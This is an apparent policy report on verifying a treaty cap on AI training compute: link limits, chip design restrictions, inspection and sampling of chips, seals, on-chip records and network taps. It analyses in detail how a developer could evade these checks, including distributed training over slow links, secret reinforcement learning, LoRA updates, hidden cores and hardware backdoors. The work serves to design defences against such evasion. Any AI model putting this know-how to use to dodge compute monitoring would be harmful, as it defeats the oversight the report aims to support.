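Rahman has estimated how slower connections would affect a developer who trains secretly across small sites. In the simulations below, each site stays within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and together the sites match a training run of 10^25 FLOP in one data centre.

| Connection at each site | In MB/s | Sites | Model size (parameters) | Hardware cost |
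|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 125 | 16 | 91 billion | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 37.5 | 23 | 91 billion | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 12.5 | 34 | 160 billion | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 3.75 | 168 | 250 billion | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 1.25 | 3,082 | 310 billion | $2.79 billion |

Cutting the speed from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s raises the cost by a factor of about 2.4, and cutting it again to 10 Mbit/s raises the cost by a further factor of 91. At 10 Mbit/s, which is close to the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the chips mostly wait for data. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 3,082 such sites could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, but the simulated run uses only about 1% of that.

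The minimum could be lower than $2.79 billion. At 10 Mbit/s, the simulator switches from sites that hold complete models to pairs of sites in which each site holds half a model. Rahman writes elsewhere in the same paper that DiLoCo remains workable over slower connections if developers compress the updates more and exchange them less often. By his formula for a 250-billion-parameter model, tripling the number of steps between exchanges lowers efficiency by only two to three percentage points. A developer who could do that without other losses might need far fewer sites than the table's last row shows.

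Even so, Rahman does not recommend capping internet connections. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a fast line, and the authorities cannot audit every broadband customer. The average connection uploads at 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 Mbit/s in China, and at either speed the simulated run costs less than $35 million. Hindering it would require governments to slow everyone's connection to well below the current average, which Rahman considers politically unacceptable.

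In a declared data centre, the verifier knows where the chips are and which cables leave each group, so inspectors can install a limiter on each of those cables. The limit affects only the owner of the chips, and it can be stricter than a household would accept because a rack that answers text questions needs only a megabyte or two per second. The same cap of 10 Mbit/s could therefore be practical in a declared data centre even though it would be unworkable elsewhere. It would not restrict undeclared chips.

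### How large a group can be

No limit on outside links prevents training within a group of well-connected chips. How large the group may be depends on the cap on training runs:

**largest safe group (H100s) = training cap ÷ (speed of one H100 × utilisation × time)**

About 20 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 740 days. Together they have 1,600 GB of memory, which is enough to run DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter but not the largest current models. Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Fable has about 6 trillion parameters, which would take up 6,000 GB at the same precision.

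Running such a model requires something like Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips. By Rahman's figures, the rack performs 162,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and twice as many at 8 bits. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months without any connection to another rack. It would pass the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in nine days, but would need 24 years to reach 10^26. Limits on links are therefore much better suited to a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP than to the 10^24 cap Scher and colleagues propose, under which the verifier would also have to monitor what each rack computes.

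If the speed of a chip is in dispute, the parties would have to use the highest plausible figure in this calculation.

### Limiting memory and routing as well

Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, proposes combining limits on links with other restrictions. Operators would divide their chips into "pods", each with just enough memory to run a model of an agreed maximum size. A device at the edge of each pod would limit traffic to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router would assign users' requests to pods at random, and pods could not communicate directly with each other.

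The memory limit works because training takes six to ten times as much high-speed memory as inference. To train a model ten times as large as the one a pod is designed to run, an operator would need roughly 60 times the pod's memory, and so would have to divide the model between many pods. Each pod would hold a few layers and pass its results to the pod with the next layers. The random router makes this very inefficient. If there are 100 pods and only one can use a given result, delivering it takes 100 attempts on average.

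Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters under these restrictions would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. An AI system produced the analysis behind that figure, and nobody has tested the design on a real cluster. The analysis uses a rack speed of 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is Nvidia's figure for data with many zeros. Rahman's figures imply less than half that speed. A slower rack loses less when it has to wait for data, so using Rahman's figures would reduce the multiple from 350 to about 160 if nothing else changed, which would still deter most developers.

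The design offers much less protection against the training of smaller models. At eight bytes per parameter, the 13.5 TB of high-speed memory in Lucid Computing's pod is enough to train a model with 1.7 trillion parameters, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-R1. The operator would not have to split the model between pods, so the random router would not hinder training. Several pods could each train a copy and exchange compressed updates. Each update would be about 45 GB, which takes six minutes to send at 125 MB/s.

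### Reinforcement learning and small updates

Limits on links are designed to prevent pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips, because much of the work is generating trial answers. A developer could generate these on declared servers that appear to be serving customers, then send the best ones to undeclared chips that calculate the updates to the model. If generation made up 90% of the computing, only the other 10% would have to be done in secret.

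The developer would then have to send the updated model back to the declared servers. At 1 MB/s, sending a complete copy of DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter would take nearly eight days. At Lucid Computing's limit of 125 MB/s, it would take an hour and a half, so updates might arrive often enough for useful training. The developer could also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. An update of 100 million parameters at two bytes each is 200 MB, which would take just over three minutes to send even at 1 MB/s.

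Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method and acknowledge that their cap may not work against either. This is a serious gap for the draft treaty, because the treaty's cap on post-training is a tenth of its cap on complete training runs. To close the gap, the verifier would have to check the content of the traffic or have the owner regularly wipe the servers' memory. Wiping a GB200 system takes about 24 hours, according to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*.

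### What limits on links cost permitted users

Operators must load a model onto the chips before running it, and in the prototype this step alone exceeded the cap. At 1 MB/s, loading Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters would take about 39 hours at two bytes per parameter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the limiter could allow rare, large transfers in one direction, or that operators could load models only from a server that the verifier trusts. The trusted server is safer because an exception for large transfers would let a developer load an updated model after each round of secret training.

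The appropriate limit also depends on what users send. The image test involved one request every two seconds on very few chips, and a busy rack would need a much higher limit. Lucid Computing estimates that a 72-chip rack needs 5 to 6 MB/s for incoming text, with a generous allowance for overhead, but 30 to 60 MB/s if users send many images. A limit of 1 MB/s per rack would shut out users who send many images, while a limit high enough to serve them would also give a cheating developer more bandwidth. The parties could set different limits for text and image services, but inspectors would then have to check which service each rack was providing.

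Operators would also have to reorganise their systems. Many AI services search the web or run code while they answer a question. Under Lucid Computing's design, those searches and programs would run on computers outside the pods. The company expects only modest changes for simple text services, but much more disruption for researchers who debug programs interactively, fine-tune models or write their own low-level code. Weather models and other large scientific simulations often need constant traffic between servers, so they would have to run on exempt machines under closer supervision.

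### Caps on the speed of a chip

An agreement could instead limit how many operations each chip performs per second. Users would then have chips like the H20, which has slow arithmetic and fast memory. According to Tang and Tran, the H20 was the most powerful AI chip that Chinese firms could legally buy before the United States opened the way for H200 exports.

A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits needs about 6 × 10^15 operations to process a prompt of 100,000 tokens. At peak speed, an H100 would take 6 seconds and an H20 about 40. To generate the answer, the chip must read 60 GB of parameters for each token, and here the H20 is slightly faster, at about 67 tokens per second compared with the H100's 56. A cap on arithmetic speed therefore affects people who submit long documents much more than people who ask short questions. It would also make serving many users at once more expensive,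 because that takes more arithmetic per byte read.

A developer could train with seven H20s in place of each H100. Their links are as fast as the H100's, so the main obstacles are the cost, the electricity and the larger number of chips to coordinate. A cap on chip speed makes a secret cluster bigger and easier to find, but it prevents training only if the parties also limit the number of chips. Differences in speed are also hard to observe, because a faster chip and a slower one can look identical from outside.

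A chip can also be made to stop working or slow down when its licence expires. CNAS (2024) describes a security module that keeps a chip working only while the manufacturer or a regulator renews its key. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Hospitals and companies would depend on a foreign or international authority to keep their computers running, and many governments would probably refuse to accept this.

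### Caps on number formats

Developers can run many finished models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, while training has traditionally needed 16 or 32 bits for at least part of the work. An agreement might therefore allow only chips limited to the shorter formats. Google's first tensor processing unit, which it began using in 2015, multiplied 8-bit integers and served only for inference. The next generation could also train models.

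This difference has become less useful as developers have learned to train with shorter numbers. DeepSeek trained much of its V3 model in 8-bit arithmetic. Its engineers found that the H800 rounded long sums too coarsely in that format, so they moved partial sums to other circuits on the chip at short intervals. Software can also build longer numbers out of shorter ones, as on the Ascend 910A, so a format cap would slow training without preventing it.

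The restriction would also affect users. Owners of models that work only at 16 bits would have to convert them, which could introduce errors. Scientists who simulate the climate or the behaviour of molecules often need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and could not use the restricted chips for those simulations. An inspector would have to examine the circuits to confirm the restriction, because a test program's failure to run in a longer format would not prove that the chip lacked the circuits for that format.

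### Caps on memory

Limiting memory comes closer to the SALT II idea. An AI chip's high-speed memory sits in separate stacks beside the processor, so an inspector with the right equipment can count the stacks, and adding more after manufacture is difficult. A memory cap would also rely on a real difference between workloads, since training needs extra memory.

However, inference needs spare memory too. While a model writes an answer, the chips store intermediate results for every token of the conversation to avoid recalculating them. Longer conversations and more users take up more memory. In Lucid Computing's example, a model of 6,000 GB leaves about 7,000 GB for these results. If the parties removed most of that margin, the rack could still run the model, but for fewer people at a time and at a higher cost per answer.

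The margin also makes it possible to train smaller models. A rack with no spare memory, just large enough for a model with 6 trillion parameters at one byte per parameter, could still train one with 750 billion parameters at eight bytes each. Developers can also keep some of the training data in the server's ordinary memory and fetch it when needed. This slows training, but it means that a cap on high-speed memory alone does not firmly limit model size.

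### Inference-only chips

Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues propose inference-only chips, which go further than a cap on one feature. Restricting a chip to inference is difficult because training and inference share most of their arithmetic. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, two of which calculate the model's output, as in inference. The other four are also mostly multiplications of large grids of numbers, so a chip that runs inference quickly can usually perform them too.

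Product names don't show how training chips differ from inference chips. Amazon sells Inferentia2 chips for inference and Trainium chips for training. According to its technical documentation, the first Trainium has the same type of core and the same amount of memory as Inferentia2, but more links to other chips. The most important difference in this case is the number of links, which an interconnect limit would control.

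A manufacturer could strengthen the restriction by making the chip load only parameters with an approved digital signature. A developer could still calculate updates on the chip, but could not load the resulting model without approval. The check would also have to cover small additions such as LoRA updates. Hospitals and companies that adapt models to their own data would need approval for every new version, and whoever held the signing key would have great power over which models people could use.

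The most restrictive design stores a model's parameters permanently in the chip's circuits. The chip can run that model very efficiently but can never run another, so the owner would have to replace the chip to correct a dangerous fault in the model. Buyers would accept this only for models they expected to use for years.

Any of these designs would hinder some safety research. Researchers use gradients to study which parts of a model produce a given answer, and inference-only chips are designed to be bad at calculating gradients. The researchers would need supervised access to a limited number of unrestricted chips. Inference-only chips could also still generate the trial answers for reinforcement learning, so a developer with a few ordinary chips could do much of a training run on inference-only ones.

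Chips made before the restriction would weaken it for years, because nearly all of them can be used for training. Even if every factory switched to inference-only chips tomorrow, the parties would have to monitor the older chips until they wore out or their owners agreed to destroy them.

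## Checking that chips match the agreed design

A design restriction helps a verifier only if the installed chips match the agreed design. Suppose the parties agree on an inference-only chip with 20 cores and no 16-bit arithmetic. A factory could deliver chips that pass every ordinary test but have 32 cores or undeclared arithmetic units. As with disputed speeds, a performance test cannot rule out this latent capacity. The verifier has to examine how the manufacturer built the chip and then make sure that nobody changes it.

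### Limits in firmware and limits in the circuits

A manufacturer can limit a chip through firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its settings. This costs little and can work on chips that customers already own. But the owner has physical access to the chip. Shavit (2023) writes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that hardware-security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's checks on its own firmware. Nvidia used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards in 2021, and users had fully defeated the limit by the following year.

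A firmware limit also depends on the chipmaker, because the chip accepts only versions with the chipmaker's digital signature. A government could order its own chipmaker to sign a version without the limit. Unless the chip blocks downgrades, its owner could also install an older signed version that lacks the limit. An owner running other firmware could switch to the agreed version just before an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to show that the agreed firmware was running all along. For example, a counter in the hardware could record any time spent running other firmware, or the verifier could query the chip at random moments.

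A limit set by leaving circuits out of a chip lasts as long as the chip does, because software cannot add a missing multiplier. The verifier can therefore concentrate on confirming that the circuits are missing. But the parties cannot relax the limit without replacing the chips, and they cannot apply it to chips that already exist.

Many products lie between these two cases. The manufacturer builds the circuit and then disconnects it by breaking a microscopic fuse. A broken fuse is harder to reverse than a software setting, but the circuit is still there, so the verifier has to make sure nothing else on the chip can switch it on.

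### Evidence of latent capacity

Disabled cores are hard to judge because chips are routinely sold with them. The 20-core version of Huawei's Ascend 910B may have 12 disabled cores. If those cores worked, the chip would be 60% faster than declared, and 10,000 such chips would have about 1,900 H100-equivalents of undeclared computing power.

Microscope images would show that the 12 cores exist, but the verifier would need the factory's test records to learn whether they work. Those records should list the cores that failed on each chip, and the verifier could check them by testing a few chips in a laboratory. The verifier could also compare which cores are off across many chips. Faults occur in different places on different chips, so if the same 12 cores are off on every chip, the manufacturer probably chose them. If the positions vary, some of the disabled cores may still work, because a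 factory that sells a 20-core model also switches off good cores on chips with fewer than 12 faulty cores.

Large circuits that are missing from the declared drawings are easy to find. One core of the first Ascend 910 takes up more than 1% of the die, so an undeclared core would show up in a fairly coarse image. A circuit of a few hundred transistors is far harder to find, and it might be enough to cancel a limit elsewhere on the chip.

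An undeclared number format may not need a separate circuit, since one multiplier can handle several formats. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, so one built for 16 bits looks too large on a chip declared as 8-bit only. Engineers could then reconstruct the circuit from the images to see which formats it accepts. Compilers and mathematical libraries that support the undeclared format are also evidence, because the owner would need them to use it.

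Examining a chip's circuits cannot show whether it is running above its declared clock speed. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal how fast it is running. Power use is a second indicator, since a faster clock needs more power and usually a higher voltage. A chip that runs 20% faster at a 10% higher voltage uses roughly 45% more power, and the cooling system has to remove the extra heat. The instruments would have to stay in place between inspections, because an owner can change the clock speed in moments.

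The remaining case is a design that complies today but is meant for later conversion. Japan built its four Mogami-class cruisers in the 1930s, when the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the number of cruisers it could arm with 8-inch guns. Each ship carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which put it in a lighter category. The designers had always planned for larger guns, and in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaty system, Japan rearmed each ship with ten 8-inch guns. An inspector who measured the original guns would have found nothing wrong, because the evidence of the planned conversion was in what else the mountings could carry and in the twenty new turrets that Japan needed.

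Inspectors of AI hardware would look for similar room to expand, such as empty places for memory beside the processor, unused link ports, and power supplies rated well above the declared need. These features can also have innocent explanations. For example, the 80-gigabyte H100 has room for six stacks of memory and uses five. The parties could require owners to declare and explain such features before delivery, and inspectors could watch for orders of the missing parts.

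### Design files, factories and packaging plants

The earliest evidence is the design files. Engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what a chip should do. Software converts this description into a list of connected logic gates, and then into a layout that shows the position of every transistor and wire. The verifier has to confirm that the finished chip matches the declared layout and that the layout matches the declared circuit.

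Inspectors could check the layout against the circuit by running the design software again, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, according to figures that Baker and colleagues cite. Inspectors could instead work backwards from a scanned chip to its circuit, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its original description as an open research problem.

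Even if a chip matches the declared design perfectly, the design itself could contain a hidden function. Much research on hardware tampering assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory, but under a treaty one government might control both. Engineers from the other side would have to review the design. They could use mathematical proof to verify small, critical parts, such as the circuit that checks firmware signatures.

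At the factory, inspectors could examine the photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of a chip. One set of masks prints a whole production run, so checking the masks covers many chips at once. Inspectors would have to make sure the factory used only those masks. They would also have to watch for changes in the chemical treatment of the silicon, which can alter a circuit's behaviour without changing its visible shape.

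The packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory on a common base. An inspector there can count the pieces of silicon that go into each package. X-rays allow some checks after the package is closed, but they miss fine detail. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that in CoWoS, the packaging method used for many of Nvidia's AI chips, X-ray images cannot adequately resolve some of the wiring layers in the base. An X-ray may therefore confirm the number of memory stacks without showing how all of them are connected.

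### Serial numbers and random samples

Inspectors cannot examine every chip in detail, so they need to select a sample and confirm that the chips they receive are the ones they selected. In Shavit's procedure, an inspector first checks the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip so that it is readable both on the surface and electronically. A match also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip.

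A dishonest owner might copy a chip's identifying number onto another chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn of serious doubts about the security of the secret keys used to identify some chips. For chips that inspectors visit in person, they mention the simple alternative of applying glue mixed with glitter and photographing the pattern. The glitter settles at random, so the pattern would be very hard to copy.

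The chance that a random sample contains at least one altered chip is:

**detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If someone has altered a fraction f of the chips, each sampled chip has a 1 − f chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all n chips in the sample are unaltered is (1 − f)^n. With 1% of chips altered, the 299 samples mentioned earlier for joint speed tests give a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99^299).

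| Share of chips altered | Samples for 95% probability | Samples for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When alterations are ten times rarer, the verifier needs about ten times as many samples. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 chips are enough for a stock of 100,000 or 10 million.

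These figures are correct only if the examination detects every altered chip in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs to examine 598 chips instead of 299. If it never detects a particular alteration, no sample is large enough to reveal it.

A stricter compute cap requires more inspection because a country can break it by altering a smaller share of its chips. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, and each altered chip conceals the capacity of one extra H100. About 80 H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the country could break the cap by altering only 0.08% of its chips. The verifier would have to sample 3,744 chips to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the country would have to alter 8% of its chips, and a sample of 36 would be enough.

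The formula also assumes that every chip is equally likely to be picked. If the owner keeps all the altered chips in one building and the inspectors visit another, the inspectors will find none of them, however many chips they test. The inspectors should therefore draw serial numbers at random from the full register after the owner has submitted it, and the owner should have to produce those chips quickly. Sampling cannot detect undeclared chips, because a chip that is missing from the register cannot be drawn.

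Routine checks of this kind take a lot of staff. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample to find evidence of a single prohibited run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. In his scheme, inspectors examine records that each chip keeps of its work and look for signs of tampering. To have a 90% chance of finding evidence within 30 days of the end of the run, they would need to take 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, his formula gives about 2.3 million samples a year, which would take about 2,300 inspectors. These estimates don't include taking chips apart, which is much slower.

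### What microscopes can detect

A laboratory usually has to destroy a chip to see all of its circuits. Technicians grind or etch the chip away one layer at a time and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. At the price Rahman uses, about $25,000 per H100, a sample of 299 chips would cost about $7.5 million before any laboratory work. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which the manufacturer supplies a batch, the verifier chooses some chips to destroy, and the customer uses the rest. The manufacturer has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which chips the verifier will destroy.

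The best public test of this kind of imaging comes from Bochum, Germany. Puschner, Moos, Becker and others (2022) compared microscope images of four chips with their design files. The smallest features the factories could reliably make on these chips ranged from 90 nanometres down to 28. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, and another looked for them without knowing what or where they were. The first team changed the files because it could not alter finished chips, and this creates the same mismatch.

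Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that the searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one. Dirt also made the search harder, because at 28 nanometres a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

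In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method. They located the tiny vertical connections in each cell, averaged their positions over many copies of the same cell type, and checked whether each cell fitted its declared type better than any other type. The new method found all the planted changes, but it raised many more false alarms than the older one on the 65-nanometre chip.

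They then considered an opponent who chose the changes carefully, and the results were less encouraging. All four cell libraries they studied contained pairs of cells that do different things but look almost the same. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs had identical patterns of connections, so this method could not have told them apart even with perfect images of that layer. Sharper microscopes would help with noise and dirt, but not with cells that really look alike. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as features shrink, though they studied only one chip at 28 nanometres and none of the far finer chips used for AI.

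A cooperative designer can address this problem by leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. Any such cell in a finished chip would then stand out, because the approved design would contain nothing similar. Redesigning a small processor at 28 nanometres without the nine cell types in those five pairs increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A treaty could require this for new AI chips, but it would not help with chips already in use.

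The Bochum tests concern changes to single cells, which matter most for backdoors, hidden circuits that let someone bypass a chip's security. Undeclared computing capacity usually takes up far more space, so a verifier can count cores or measure multipliers with much coarser images, and lookalike cells will not hide an entire core. Single cells also matter if the limit depends on a small piece of control circuitry.

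X-ray methods that leave the chip intact are far too slow for whole chips. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory scanner that took just over 10 hours to record about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip made with 130-nanometre technology. The same scan took about 240 hours with the earlier detector, and the researchers think the new one could have reached similar quality in under two hours. An H100's die measures 814 square millimetres. If its circuits were 10 micrometres deep, one such scanner would need nearly 8,000 years at the recorded speed, or about 1,500 years at two hours per scan. It would also have to resolve much smaller features. Synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, are faster and sharper, but few laboratories have one.

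### Finding backdoors in a large stock of chips

Baker and colleagues believe that states could find hardware backdoors at scale by dismantling a random sample of chips, scanning the layers and checking the circuits. They rate these steps as technically demanding and say that oversight of manufacturing could supplement or replace them. The inspections could be slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To speed them up, they propose that laboratories process many chips at once, use many electron beams on each layer, and remove a different number of layers from each of several copies of a chip to photograph all the layers at the same time. The laboratories could also examine only certain parts, such as the module that stores the chip's secret keys.

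Using a different copy of the chip for each layer saves time but weakens the sampling. If an alteration is visible in only one of 100 layers, a laboratory that photographs one layer per chip will usually miss it. To examine each layer in 299 different chips, the laboratory would have to destroy 29,900 chips, which would cost about $750 million at $25,000 each. The method is better suited to establishing what a design contains than to finding a few altered chips.

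Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic. They know of no non-destructive way to prove that a chip made with the most advanced technology complies, and no way at all to prove that two chips are identical. In their view, a state that has dismantled dozens of chips still cannot be sure about the next one. They doubt that anyone can verify such chips after manufacture unless the parties build them together.

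The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they have different violations in mind. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can seriously constrain a cheater who has to alter many chips. They worry about a single altered chip that gives an outsider access to everything inside a protected cluster, which sampling will almost certainly miss. Violating a compute cap takes many chips or large hidden circuits, so it mostly falls under the first kind of violation. But a verifier that relies on a chip's own security features to record its work also has to worry about a single altered chip.

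### Seals and enclosures

After an approved chip is installed, someone might swap it for another, attach extra memory or links, or interfere with its security circuits. Shavit argues that most physical attacks on a chip damage it in ways that the owner could hardly hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging, which shows that somebody has opened it. Tamper-resistant packaging is meant to keep people out, which is much harder to achieve against a state with time and money.

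Ansari therefore recommends tamper evidence as the standard, as in the IAEA's nuclear inspections. The agency cannot stop a government from opening its own storeroom, so it uses seals and cameras to detect interference with nuclear material. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to examine the chip, although it does not show what the owner did.

Instead of sealing each chip, the parties could seal an enclosure around a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Harack and colleagues describe such enclosures, monitored with cameras, acoustic detectors and motion sensors that can reveal interference without recording what the chips compute. Inspectors would do most of their work when the enclosure is set up. They would return for random checks, when the verifier demands a visit, and when the owner wants to replace equipment. In a cluster with thousands of chips, some will fail every week, so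 the parties would need a quick routine for replacing parts and resealing the enclosure.

Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the devices that still need to be designed and manufactured. Seals also don't prevent firmware changes, because an owner can install new firmware through a network cable without touching the casing. An unbroken seal is therefore weak evidence that a limit set in firmware still applies, but much stronger evidence if the limit comes from leaving circuits out of the chip.

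### Trade secrets and military chips

Owners will object that these inspections expose their trade secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that leading manufacturers such as TSMC and designers such as Nvidia owe their position partly to these secrets, and that their governments would see losing them as an economic and even a military danger. The researchers expect intense resistance to any joint inspection of advanced chip production unless someone finds a way to do it without revealing the secrets.

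The objection is weaker for finished chips on the market. Anyone who can buy one can already take it apart, using established industry methods that companies use in patent disputes. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, so disclosing it might do less harm than it seems. This argument does not apply to designs a country has never sold abroad, or to the manufacturing process, which a finished chip reveals only in part.

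Sharing full design files also creates a risk for armed forces and intelligence agencies that use the same chips, because a rival who studies the files to confirm that a limit is real may also find weaknesses to attack. A register can be sensitive too if it shows where military chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest that a government could take public responsibility for a chip without revealing its exact location, and they advise states to keep AI chips away from military sites so that inspectors have no reason to go there.

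A visit to an ordinary data centre exposes much less. An inspector without instruments sees the building, the equipment and the cables, which the visit is meant to check. If the owner still refuses the visit, Shavit suggests removing the storage drives from the selected servers and taking the chips to a neutral site.

The parties could also let a computer compare the images with the design files and report only whether they match. Neither side's engineers would then see the other's design. But the owner would have to trust that the computer does not leak the files, and the verifier would have to trust its answer, so both would need to inspect its chips first. They could build the computer from older chips with larger features, which laboratories can image more reliably. Those chips are slow, but the parties could wait overnight for the result.

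## Recording how declared chips are used

Even if inspectors confirm that a cluster contains the agreed chips and that every seal is intact, the owner could have used those chips for a prohibited training run since the last visit. The verifier therefore needs a record of what the chips did between visits. The chips can keep this record themselves, or the parties can attach equipment that records what goes in and out of them.

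### Records kept by the chip

A meter on the chip would count operations as they happen. This would settle much of the dispute over speed, because the verifier would no longer have to multiply a disputed speed by the running time. The H100 already has counters, but its owner can reach them too easily through firmware. Ansari describes a more secure design by Petrie, which spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and it halts the logic around it when the allowance runs out. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

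A licence, which is a short message digitally signed with a private key, renews the allowance. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key fixed in its circuits, so whoever holds the private key decides how long the chip can run. The licence records how much work the key holder authorised, but not whether that work was training or inference. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the owner's chips could issue the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips, to keep a rival from switching off the owner's hardware. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not refuse one.

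An attestation is a signed report of the software that a chip has loaded. The manufacturer burns a private key into each chip, and at start-up the chip checks its firmware and uses the key to sign a description of it. The H100 can already do this. In principle, such a chip could also certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. A large training run needs thousands of chips, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the protected mode behind these reports did not yet work across several AI chips.

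Petrie and colleagues (2025) would move the record-keeping to a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip. Both would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure, and all instructions and data for the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It could count operations without counting the same work twice, and sign a record of the training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys or blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect strong physical security to take several years. Nobody has published a figure for how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip.

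Ansari concludes that all four methods need more research before a treaty could rely on them. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

### Why a rival may reject the chip's reports

American inspectors would have reason to doubt an attestation from a Huawei chip. Huawei installed the private key, so the Chinese government could order the company to keep a copy and sign false reports with it. Chinese inspectors would have the same objection to Nvidia's chips. A meter that counts a chip's operations has a similar problem, because the manufacturer that may have understated the chip's speed would also have designed the meter.

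A rival might not trust a chip's records even if the manufacturer is honest. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues still see one great advantage in the chip's own records, because they come directly from the code and data, while any device outside the chip has to infer what happened inside.

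A guarantee processor is easier to accept because it can be a simple chip with a published design, but someone still has to manufacture it. Cankaya, of MIRI, writes in his 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's processors.

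### Training transcripts

Checking training by repeating parts of it goes back to "proof-of-learning", a method by Jia and colleagues. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records which data came next. A checker can start from one snapshot, repeat the training steps that followed, and see whether the result matches the next snapshot.

Shavit turned this into a scheme for treaties in 2023. The chip's firmware regularly computes a hash of the parameters, a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all. Nobody can work back from the hash to the parameters or, in practice, find other data with the same hash. The hashes therefore commit the developer to one history of the training run without revealing the model. The developer later hands over a training transcript with the parameter snapshots, training data and code, and the verifier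 repeats parts of the run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

Rivals would find it hard to trust the firmware that makes the hashes, because it runs on the owner's chips. They would need mutually trusted computers to repeat the calculation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". The protocols are also immature. A developer might be able to construct snapshots that pass the test without doing the claimed training, so Baker and colleagues would add tests meant to catch this.

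### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. If taps cover every cable that leaves a group of chips, the verifier gets a record of that traffic that does not depend on the chips' firmware. Stock exchanges already use taps to prove who traded when, and the German exchange operator has installed 60 of them.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates what taps would cost at different places in a data centre.

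| Place | Traffic | Share the taps could record | Cost, as a share of the data centre's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables to the outside world | questions, answers, operators' commands | all | below 0.01% |
| Links to storage | models, training data, snapshots | probably all, as hashes | 0.3% to 0.5% |
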